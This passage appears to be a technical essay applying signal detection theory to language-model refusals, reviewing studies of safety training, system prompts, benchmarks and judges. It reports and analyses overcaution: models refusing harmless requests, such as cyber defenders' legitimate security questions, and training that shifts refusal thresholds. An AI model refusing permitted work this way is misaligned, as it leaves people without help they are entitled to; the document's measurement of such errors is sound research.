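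If every safe reply to an unsafe prompt counts as a refusal, the criterion c is 0.6 for P-SACPO and between −0.5 and −0.8 for SafeDPO, depending on the correction for a perfect score. SafeDPO is clearly stricter. Its sensitivity could be about equal to P-SACPO's or considerably higher, because 200 prompts are too few to distinguish a miss rate of zero from one of 1%.

### Looking for a test that varies the cost

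No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied λ_D, λ_U or C and counted both refusal errors at each setting. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a safety method for long conversations, comes closest. It varied a different setting, the penalty radius, on Llama-3.1-8B. As the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 12.2% to 47.5%, compared with 5.5% before training, while the average success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 31.3% to 23.6%. If attacks and harmless look-alikes were equally common, a radius of 0.2 would be better than 0.01 only if a successful attack was more than 4.6 times as bad as a false refusal.

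*TherapyGym* (2026) tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on therapy chatbots. The violation rate was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. The larger penalties often destabilised training, so the choice of 0.1 reflects training stability as well as how bad a violation is.

Some algorithms also cancel out the size of the penalty a developer sets. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers earn the same reward and the eighth incurs a penalty, the eighth gets a standardised score of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, whatever the size of the penalty. *TAP* (2026), which trains agents to carry out real tasks safely, multiplied its negative rewards by 4 and by 8. Even where violations decreased,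 the agents did not check more often before acting. Making a penalty ten times as large may therefore have almost no effect on the threshold.

### Who should set the ratio

Evidence alone can't supply a cost ratio. Medicine has the same problem with treatments that help some patients and harm others. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) discusses a rule that recommends treatment if the probability of benefit is at least w / (1 + w), where w is how many times worse a harm is than an equal benefit. With w = 3, this is KTO's 75% rule. In one of the paper's examples, trial data show only that the probability of benefit is between 1/2 and 2/3. The rule favours treatment if w = 1 and rejects it if w is above 2. If w is between 1 and 2, two doctors could accept all the data and still disagree.

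Developers now usually make the choice, often through a default or a points system. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. On a sensitive but legitimate prompt, a safe answer earns 0.5 points and complying earns another 1.0. To maximize its points, a model unsure which kind of prompt it has should refuse once the probability that the prompt is harmful exceeds 40%. Few people would choose that threshold for instructions that could kill someone.

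The argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they see the traffic and can test the consequences, while a user who intends harm would give a miss no weight. But developers don't bear the full consequences of either error. Users lose the help and other people suffer the harm, while a developer mainly risks bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers. A dangerous answer makes news more easily than thousands of needless refusals, so developers probably give misses more weight, relative to needless refusals, than the public would when the harm is minor. They may give too little weight to rare catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

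Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO with equal weights follows the majority of raters, contrary to theories of justice such as John Rawls's that give priority to the worst-off. They also warn that the people whose preferences make up the usual datasets don't represent the wider population. Raising λ_U to 3 lets any group larger than a quarter of the raters veto an answer. That protects people whom the answer would hurt, but it also lets a minority block information that another minority needs, such as information about contraception.

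False refusals can also burden some users more than others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares how much usefulness users of different languages lose to safety training. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, refusals account for most of the loss, but on XSTest and the rest of OR-Bench, much of it comes from worse answers that aren't refusals. Counting refusals therefore underestimates the loss from strictness, and by different amounts for different users.

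A developer could also offer several ratios. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains models with adjustable weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. Given a sexually explicit request, the model with equal weights declines but offers a milder romantic scene. A publisher of adult fiction and a school could reasonably want different weights. Offering a choice works best when the user bears most of the risk. It is much harder to justify when the harm falls on third parties, because they have no say in the setting. For those harms, the strongest case is for a public minimum that neither users nor developers can lower.

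### Different ratios for different harms

A single penalty for complying with harmful requests can be too strict for some requests and too lenient for others. Suppose any refusal costs 1 unit and complying with a harmful request costs C. If the request might lead to a mild insult, with C = 4, the model should refuse when the probability of harm is above 25%. If it might lead to many deaths, with C = 1,000, the cut-off should be 0.1%. Using a penalty of 50 for both puts both cut-offs at 2%, so the model refuses many low-stakes requests it should answer, and its cut-off for the dangerous ones is twenty times too high.

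Elkan's example of credit card fraud has the same structure. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance. With the other payoffs in the example, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $5,000 purchase when it exceeds 2.3%. The bank can use one fraud detector for both and change only the cut-off.

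Safety training already makes some distinctions of this kind. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use category policies and graded safety scores. *GuardPaint* (2026), a safety method for image generators, gave its KTO loss weights of 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence. With balanced data, those weights correspond to approval requirements of 83% for nudity and 92% for violence. GuardPaint later switched from KTO to BCO because of training failures. SafeDPO and BSO can't make such distinctions because their safety labels are yes-or-no.

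Separate ratios for each category are harder to achieve in a language model than in a bank's fraud system, because training on one category affects the others. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on about 700 refusals from one category of harm made models more inclined to refuse well beyond that category. The training data contained no helpful answers to counteract this. A developer who wants a very low cut-off for weapons and a moderate one for insults would need helpful examples close to both boundaries and would have to measure both kinds of error in each category.

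## Measuring a refusal threshold, and what the measurement can show

Measuring both kinds of error requires a set of harmful requests, a set of harmless ones, and a rule for deciding which replies count as refusals. Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests and 10 of 250 harmless ones. Its hit rate H is 95% and its false-alarm rate F is 4%. Since z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.04) = −1.751, its sensitivity d′ is 3.40 and its criterion c is 0.05.

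The formulas fail when a model refuses every harmful request or no harmless ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A perfect score on a finite test doesn't show that the true rate is exactly 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the log-linear correction, citing Stanislaw and Todorov. It adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal to each set:

H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

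F = (harmless requests refused + 0.5) / (harmless requests + 1)

In the example, the correction lowers d′ only from 3.40 to 3.35, but it has a much larger effect in a small test. A model that makes no errors gets a d′ of 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, but only 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 harmless ones.

Small tests are also imprecise. For a model whose true rates are 90% and 10%, the standard error of d′ is about 0.13 when the test uses 600 and 250 requests, and about 0.7 when it uses 8 and 20. The standard error of c is half as large in both cases, because c is half the sum of the two z-scores and d′ is their difference.

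### Equal accuracy, opposite thresholds

Two invented models, A and B, take a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy if 1% of requests are harmful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 30% | 84% | 70% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| B | 70% | 2% | 84% | 98% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Both models are right 84% of the time and distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well, but A refuses nearly a third of harmless requests, while B answers nearly a third of harmful ones. Changing the mix of requests changes the models' accuracy but not d′ or c, which are calculated from H and F, because each of those rates is measured on only one kind of request.

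Some researchers prefer Youden's J, which is H − F. J doesn't depend on the mix of requests, but it does depend on the threshold. A and B both have a J of 0.68, and moving either model's threshold to the midpoint would raise its J to 0.80 without increasing the model's sensitivity.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on protein-design prompts that varied the riskiness of the target protein but kept the task the same. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787) but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. Lower sensitivity would explain this, but so would a stricter threshold if the earlier versions already refused nearly all of those prompts.

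One model can have higher sensitivity than another but lower accuracy, as Gondil (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then answered the same requests in a fresh conversation. The signal in this analysis is an actual refusal, and a "yes" response is a prediction of one. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2, but its predictions were right only 80.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2. Llama predicted refusal far too readily, with a c of −0.86 compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.2.

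### What system prompts change

A system prompt gives the model a developer's instructions before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether changing the system prompt makes models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more likely to refuse. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following higher-priority instructions, treating quoted text as data, giving safe help, and analysing harmful text without acting on it.

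Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts named the priority, as in "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." Explicit prompts stated when to apply it, and prompts at the third level added a fallback for uncertain cases. Three wordings at each level made 72 system prompts.

Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests, 600 harmful and 250 harmless, under every system prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

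Across the 13 models, c averaged 0.302 under "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and every model was stricter under "refuse" prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer prompts also made models stricter:

| Clarity | Average c | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
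| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit with a fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 |

The differences in d′ between levels of clarity were not statistically significant. Prompt family did have a significant effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under "clarify" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compare these effects using partial eta squared, the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Prompt family had a partial eta squared of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. The choice of model had far larger effects, at 0.942 for c and 0.914 for d′.

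The values 0.286 and 0.080 make the contrast look larger than it is. The widest gap in c between families was 0.25, and the gap in d′ between "answer" and "evidence" prompts was 0.21. Variation in c is easier to detect because c has half the standard error of d′. The criterion still affects refusals more, because a change of 0.25 in c moves both z-scores by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ moves each by about 0.1. The agreement of all 13 models is the stronger evidence that system prompts move the threshold.

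The frontier models' individual scores deserve little weight because they come from a few requests repeated under many system prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d′ of 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88. The repetition reduces some of the noise, but it can't show how a model would handle other harmful requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, of which only 8 were harmful, prompt family again affected c more than d′ (0.215 versus 0.060).

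### Replies between refusal and compliance

The calculation of d′ and c allows only two outcomes, but Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six types. Each of these prompt families made its intended type of reply more common:

| Prompt family | Intended reply | Share under other families | Share under this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuse | Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
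| Clarify | Clarifying question | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe help | Safe alternative or limited help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hierarchy | Keeping to higher-priority instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Source isolation | Treating outside text as data | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These shares come from 2.4 million replies, including replies to a benchmark of conflicting instructions that was not used to calculate d′ and c.

Any response to a harmful request other than a refusal counts as a miss, including asking a would-be bomb-maker what the explosive is for. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.2. If developers then teach it to give safe alternatives to a third of the harmful requests it used to refuse, H falls to 60%, d′ falls to 1.9, and c rises to 0.7. The model would appear more lenient and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones,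 even though it gives no more dangerous help than before. This may partly explain the lower d′ under "clarify" prompts.

How partial refusals are counted can also change a ranking. When Gondil counted only full refusals, the accuracy of GPT-5.2's predictions fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed almost the same at 79.7%, which put Llama ahead. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts, which a simple refusal count misses.

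The judge adds another source of error. Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and gave it the reply but not the request. It labeled each reply three times with different instructions, and all three labels matched in 75.1% of cases. A further round of automated judging settled nearly all the rest.

One person also labelled 105 replies and agreed with the final automated label on 72 of them. Most of the disagreements were about safe help, where the labels matched in only 5 of 27 cases. The published breakdown implies only about ten disagreements over whether a reply was a refusal, so d′ and c are more trustworthy than the six-way shares. But all 105 replies came from the three frontier models, so the check doesn't directly test the labels for the other ten models, which supply most of the data.

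### OR-Bench and the correlation across models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless prompts that earlier models had tended to refuse and on 600 toxic prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89), and the paper concluded that most models achieved safety by over-refusing. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of these harmless prompts and Claude 3 Opus 91.0%, while GPT-4o refused 6.7%.

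That result describes the models of 2023 and 2024. In a later audit, Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation, which shows no such trade-off. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because the audit also counted harmless answers to toxic prompts as safe.

Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that current models refuse few of the prompts in the older over-refusal benchmarks. Jordan logged requests blocked by a provider's classifier separately from those the model itself refused. A user would see both as refusals, but retraining the model would affect only the refusals it makes itself. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models come from the service around the models, since 99.8% of the strict refusals had the same reason code.

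Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show what happens when one model changes its threshold. With equal-width evidence curves, a single model moves along

z(H) = z(F) + d′

with d′ fixed. Different models usually have different values of d′ and so lie on different curves. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful and 30% of harmless requests, and a lenient one refuses 70% and 2%. A line between these two points suggests that the strict model could cut its over-refusal to 2% and still refuse 70% of harmful requests. But its d′ is 2.2 and the lenient model's is 2.6. On its own curve, the strict model would refuse only 55% of harmful requests.

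Researchers can trace a model's own curve only by changing its threshold and testing it again. Cui and colleagues did this once, with a system prompt that told models to be helpful and safe. Without it, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 62% of toxic prompts and 12.7% of the hard harmless ones. The system prompt raised these rates by about 35 and 55 percentage points, respectively. By these approximate figures, d′ stayed at about 1.4 while c fell from 0.4 to about −1.2, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold. Mistral-large had a better trade-off, with its refusal rate rising by about 20 points on toxic prompts and about 10 points on harmless ones.

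### When the two curves differ in width

Testing the assumption that the evidence curves are equally wide requires several operating points from the same model. If the assumption holds, a plot of z(H) against z(F) has a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the signal's curve is wider.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran such a test on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using factual questions instead of safety requests. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. Across 168,000 trials, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The two instruction-tuned models had slopes further from 1 than the model without instruction tuning.

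If refusals had a slope of 0.6, changing the threshold alone would change d′. For example, the same model with the same evidence could refuse 93% of harmful and 20% of harmless requests at a strict setting (d′ = 2.3), and 78% and 2% at a lenient one (d′ = 2.8). Gupta and Tanwisuth's "answer" prompts had the highest c and also a higher d′ than two other families. Unequal widths could produce this pattern, but Gupta and Tanwisuth's curves can't test that because they assume equal widths.

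Cacioli expected temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, to change the threshold, or criterion (c), but not sensitivity. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, however, c increased and so did the area under the curve, a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume bell curves. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Higher temperatures changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate by this measure.

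In Cacioli's experiment, a cautious system prompt didn't change the criterion alone either. It lowered c by at most 0.11 and also reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth's clearer result for refusals may therefore not extend to other kinds of decision. Temperature seems to have little effect on refusals. When Cui and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate for harmless prompts fell only from 96.2% to 95.5%, although a rate so close to 100% leaves little room to show an effect.

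### The choice of requests and their labels

A model's c depends on the prompts used to test it. Cui and colleagues built their hard set from safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts and 99.8% of the hard ones. With the same toxic prompts in both calculations, switching to the hard set lowers its c by 1.1 and its d′ by 2.3. The hard set also puts the models used to select it at a disadvantage, so part of the apparent progress since 2024 may come from testing newer models on prompts that older models wrongly refused.

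*OR-Bench* is not unusual in this respect. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that choosing harmless prompts close to a model's safety boundary raised average refusal rates in every model family tested. The earlier description of Airavata-7B as unable to tell prompts apart also depends on the benchmark. It has a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.5 on OR-Bench, but its rates on XSTest give a d′ of 3.5 and a c of 0.4, which would make it fairly discerning and lenient.

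The measured threshold depends just as much on the choice of harmful requests. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. If a model had these rates and also refused 5% of harmless requests, c would be 0 on a test about violent crime and 0.9 on a test about specialized advice.

People may also disagree about which requests are harmful. Suppose 5% of the labels in each set are wrong, and a model refuses exactly the requests that are truly harmful. It would refuse 95% of the requests labelled harmful and 5% of those labelled harmless, for a d′ of only 3.3. Differences between models that score above 3.3 could reflect agreement with the labellers more than skill at recognising harm.

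A hard subset can have a high error rate even when the overall rate is low. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts their automated moderators approved as safe could be toxic. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to 1,440 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Models tend to refuse toxic prompts, so selecting the prompts that models refuse would concentrate these mistakes in the hard set, though how many ended up there is unknown.

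The judges of the answers also disagree. Al Hasan and Biswas used two models as judges, which agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts, and the other found 1.12%. If every safe reply counts as a refusal, switching judges changes d′ by 0.8 and c by 0.4. When a rate is near 0% or 100%, a few disputed replies can shift these measures more than a real change in the model would.

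### Cyber defenders and the average refusal rate

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of legitimate users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them overall.

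| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With such words | 30.5% |
| With such words and a statement of authorization | 50.0% |
| About making systems more secure | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

Judging by the percentages, only about 5% of requests contained attack vocabulary, so the overall refusal rate is close to the rate for requests without it. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that models were refusing nearly a third of the requests with attack vocabulary.

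Statements of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders' side), seemed to increase refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included such statements and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the authorized requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have treated the claim of permission as a sign of a jailbreak, since attackers make the same claim. The 50.0% figure for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a statement of authorization is much weaker evidence, because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

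The measured refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be used for", and the second could easily appear in a useful explanation of malware. In a check of 200 replies, the search flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. False matches may be more common in replies about attacks, which would exaggerate the differences between groups as well as the overall rate.

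Models may refuse defenders more often because they apply a lower threshold to them, or because attack vocabulary makes harmless requests look more harmful, so that more of them cross the same threshold. Under the equal-width model, the increase from 11.2% to 30.5% could come from a shift of 0.7 standard deviations in the evidence or from a threshold lowered by the same amount. Telling these explanations apart would require harmful requests with the same vocabulary, and the competition supplied none. If models also refused more of those, the cause could be a lower threshold, or the vocabulary could be making all requests look more harmful. In both cases, d′ for requests with this vocabulary would show whether the models could still tell attackers from defenders.

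## Does training move the threshold or sharpen the distinction?

Changing a weight, the mix of examples or an offset should shift the log-odds of refusing by about the same amount for every request. According to signal detection theory, such a shift makes the model either refuse fewer harmless requests but answer more harmful ones, or the reverse. For example, if a model refuses 90% of harmful and 20% of harmless requests, moving the threshold alone to cut over-refusal to 5% would also cut refusals of harmful requests to 68%. To reduce both errors, training must change how the model ranks requests by harmfulness, which requires information about what is harmful.

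Most results so far fit the prediction. Changing the share of refusals in the Arabic training data moved the threshold, c, but left sensitivity, d′, within 0.2 of its starting value. System prompts also affected c more than d′. Training on identical DPO pairs made one model stricter and another more lenient, but barely changed d′ in either. However, none of these experiments tried to change one quantity while holding the other fixed. Another experiment did, but it studied tool use rather than refusal.

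### Two ways to train the same model

Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions that each describe an object, its condition and a tool, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. All four cases require the same knowledge, so the model has to read the situation to answer correctly.

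A fixed rule computes how strongly the facts favour acting. If the object is v steps from its normal state and the tool moves it by m steps, the evidence is

|v| − |v + m|

A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the evidence is +2. In a dangerously wet room at 3, the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2. "Yes" is correct when the number is positive. Dong and colleagues then fit each model's answers with the curve

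probability of "yes" = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the point where the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. "Yes" means acting, so a model with a high τ is reluctant to act. Across models, τ closely follows c/d′, so τ moves towards zero when sensitivity rises, even if c stays the same.

Dong and colleagues designed the first kind of training to move only the criterion. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". Adding that difference to the activity while the model runs, which is called steering, makes it say "yes" more often. They then trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities, which is called distillation. The loss for this training did not use the correct answers, while the second kind of training used them directly. Both kinds trained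 on one half of the questions, with some extra questions for the second, and all tests used the other half.

For Qwen3-8B the results were as follows. The last two columns come from the fitted curves.

| Training | a | τ | Accuracy | "Yes" at evidence +2 | "Yes" at evidence −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 2.33 | 60% | 46% | 12% |
| Distillation from the steered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% | 91% | 52% |
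| Correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% | 90% | 10% |

Both kinds of training got the model to accept about nine in ten clearly helpful actions, but after distillation it also accepted half of the clearly harmful ones. Distillation raised accuracy by only 4 points because it moved the threshold past the best position, to a point almost as far from it as where the threshold started.

Distillation also moved the criterion towards acting in three other models, though in gemma-3-12b the shift was not quite statistically significant. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four, but for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B the data could not rule out a meaningful change.

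Each kind of training had its own control. In the first, the teacher was a copy steered by the same amount in a random direction, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. This moved Qwen3-8B's τ by only 0.04. In the second, Dong and colleagues shuffled the labels among similar questions. This lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, while the correct labels raised it by 17 to 24, so the gain depended on correct labels and not just on extra practice with the format.

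Training on correct answers also brought τ close to zero, as the theory predicts. Every situation in FLIPACT has as many "yes" as "no" questions, so a model that learns from the labels learns an even base rate along with the rule. The criterion moved nearly the full predicted distance here, but less than half of it in the Arabic refusal experiments.

The shift in threshold also generalised more widely than the gain in sensitivity. On six outside tests of planning and of when to act, distillation moved c towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that could be scored. The gain in sensitivity from correct labels on FLIPACT did not carry over to these tests, where d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and shuffled labels produced changes just as large. If refusals behave the same way, a small amount of training in one area could make a model stricter everywhere, but sharpening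 the distinction would need examples from each area.

### A preference for the word "yes"

A model may answer "yes" more often because it needs less evidence to act, or because it prefers the word "yes". Dong and colleagues separated these explanations by also asking reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. If t is the real threshold on the evidence and b is a preference for "no", the measured threshold τ is t + b with the ordinary wording and t − b with the reversed wording. A model that scores 4 with the ordinary wording and −2 with the reversed wording has t = 1 and b = 3, so most of its apparent caution is a preference for "no". In four of the 16 models tested, b was between 3 and 4 and t was within 1 of zero. The other twelve were still reluctant to act after this correction.

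The distilled shift changed sign under the reversed wording, so most of it was a preference for "yes". To test whether anything else had changed, Dong and colleagues trained more copies from a teacher altered only to give the word "yes" a higher score. They compared the two sets of copies on two tests without yes-or-no answers, where the model either calls a tool or replies in some other way. Distillation from the steered model moved the criterion further on both tests, although for Qwen3-8B the "yes"-only version produced half to three-quarters of the effect.

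Refusals have the same ambiguity. A model that often begins with "I'm sorry" may have a low threshold for harm, or it may just have learned to favour the phrase. Both lower the measured c, and we can't distinguish them by counting refusals.

### What alignment losses pull apart

Training on correct labels sharpened the distinction in FLIPACT. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how preference training might sharpen the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It shows that the common losses estimate a divergence between good and bad answers, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

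Suppose refusals make up 80% of the good examples and 30% of the bad ones. The difference between these shares, 0.5, is the total variation between the two sets. With equal weights and a threshold of zero, KTO's loss is lowest when every refusal is labeled good and every other answer bad. This mislabels 30% of the bad examples and 20% of the good ones, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5, or 1 minus the total variation. For BCO, the lowest loss is ln 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much the two sets differ. That divergence is 0.13 here, so the lowest loss is 1.12. A real policy usually can't reach these minimums, because its probabilities must sum to one, which limits the scores it can assign.

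Haldar and colleagues also propose a loss of their own, KLDO, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KLDO loss = −(average reward of good answers) + ln(average of e^reward over bad answers)

Adding the same constant to every reward changes the two terms of the KLDO loss by equal and opposite amounts, so the loss stays the same. KLDO therefore works on unpaired answers without an acceptability threshold, much as DPO does on pairs. If the constant differs from prompt to prompt, the changes do not cancel.

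The data determines whether the losses also train the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In a compliance–refusal dataset, refusing is the good answer to a harmful request and the bad answer to a harmless one. The same refusal sentence appears with both labels, so the model can reduce the loss only by telling the two kinds of request apart. Ordinary preference pairs often compare two helpful answers, and a model can learn which is better without detecting whether the request is harmful.

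The experiments support this. Haldar and colleagues trained models with KLDO on both kinds of data and measured the Bhattacharyya distance between each model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. This distance is zero when the two groups overlap completely.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-1.5B, distance | Qwen2.5-1.5B, robustness | Llama 3.2, distance | Llama 3.2, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
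| Compliance–refusal | 9.19 | 92.0 | 5.75 | 95.0 |
| Ordinary preferences | 3.34 | 60.8 | 4.53 | 31.1 |

The distance also depended on the loss. On the compliance–refusal data, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a distance of 4.10 with DPO, 4.25 with KTO and 11.77 with BCO. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, found the same order in Qwen2.5-7B, where the distance rose from 2.48 to 5.77 with DPO, 5.99 with KTO and 8.53 with BCO.

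If the two groups were normally distributed with the same covariance, the distance would equal d′²/8. Qwen2.5-7B's distance of 2.48 before alignment would then correspond to a d′ of 4.5, and the 9.19 in the table to 8.6. Both are far above the d′ of about 2.3 that fine-tuned models reached in the Arabic refusal tests. The prompts used to measure the distances may have been easier to tell apart than look-alikes, or the models may represent harm better than their refusals suggest. Either way, the distance between groups of prompts inside a model is a poor substitute for the d′ of its behaviour.

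The robustness scores don't settle the question either, because they combine resistance to attacks, the accuracy of toxicity judgements and the distance itself, and leave out refusals of harmless requests. A stricter threshold would also stop more attacks, so the correlation of −0.82 between distance and attack success on one benchmark is compatible with both explanations. Strictness alone doesn't always protect a model, though. Haldar, Mei and colleagues describe a small model, trained with GRPO on a learned reward, that refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Its robustness score was only 12.3 out of 100, which implies that most attacks still succeeded.

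### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tests a method that tries to separate toxic prompts from harmless look-alikes before safety training begins. According to the paper, training a model to refuse one prompt raises the probability that it will refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts would change the model's weights. Toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes would change the weights in very similar ways, and they still do after ordinary safety training. In one small model, the probability of refusing even a normal request about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training.

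Contrastive refinement adds a training stage before standard safety fine-tuning. This stage shows the model 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, all without answers. The loss makes the model's internal representations more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds, most strongly where the model confuses them most. It acts on a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen. The safety fine-tuning that follows uses 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

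The next table gives the published results as d′ and c. The look-alike column averages four benchmarks and leaves out XSTest, whose harmless prompts served as training data. The toxic column counts safe replies of any kind, so a harmless answer to a toxic prompt counts as a refusal. SCANS is a rival method that steers the model's internal activity during inference.

| Model | Method | Look-alikes refused | Toxic prompts answered safely | d′ | c |
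|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 22.5% | 72% | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| | SCANS | 12.5% | 65% | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| | Contrastive | 11.8% | 81% | 2.07 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 28.0% | 95% | 2.23 | −0.53 |
| | SCANS | 17.5% | 94% | 2.49 | −0.31 |
| | Contrastive | 12.0% | 94% | 2.73 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 18.3% | 93% | 2.38 | −0.28 |
| | SCANS | 11.8% | 88% | 2.36 | 0.01 |
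| | Contrastive | 8.5% | 91% | 2.71 | 0.02 |

Contrastive refinement raised sensitivity (d′) in all three models, so part of its benefit is a sharper distinction. It also made all three more lenient. The over-refusal rate F follows z(F) = −d′/2 − c, where c is the threshold, so the drop in over-refusal can be divided between the change in sensitivity and the change in threshold. The threshold accounts for about a sixth of the drop in the smallest model, three-fifths in Qwen2.5-7B and two-thirds in Llama. Because sensitivity also rose, the share of safe replies to toxic prompts fell by only one or two points in the two larger models, and in the smallest it rose from 72% to 81%.

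SCANS on Llama is almost purely a threshold shift. It cut over-refusal by more than a third, but safe replies to toxic prompts fell from 93% to 88% and d′ stayed the same. This would look like a substantial improvement if only over-refusal were measured.

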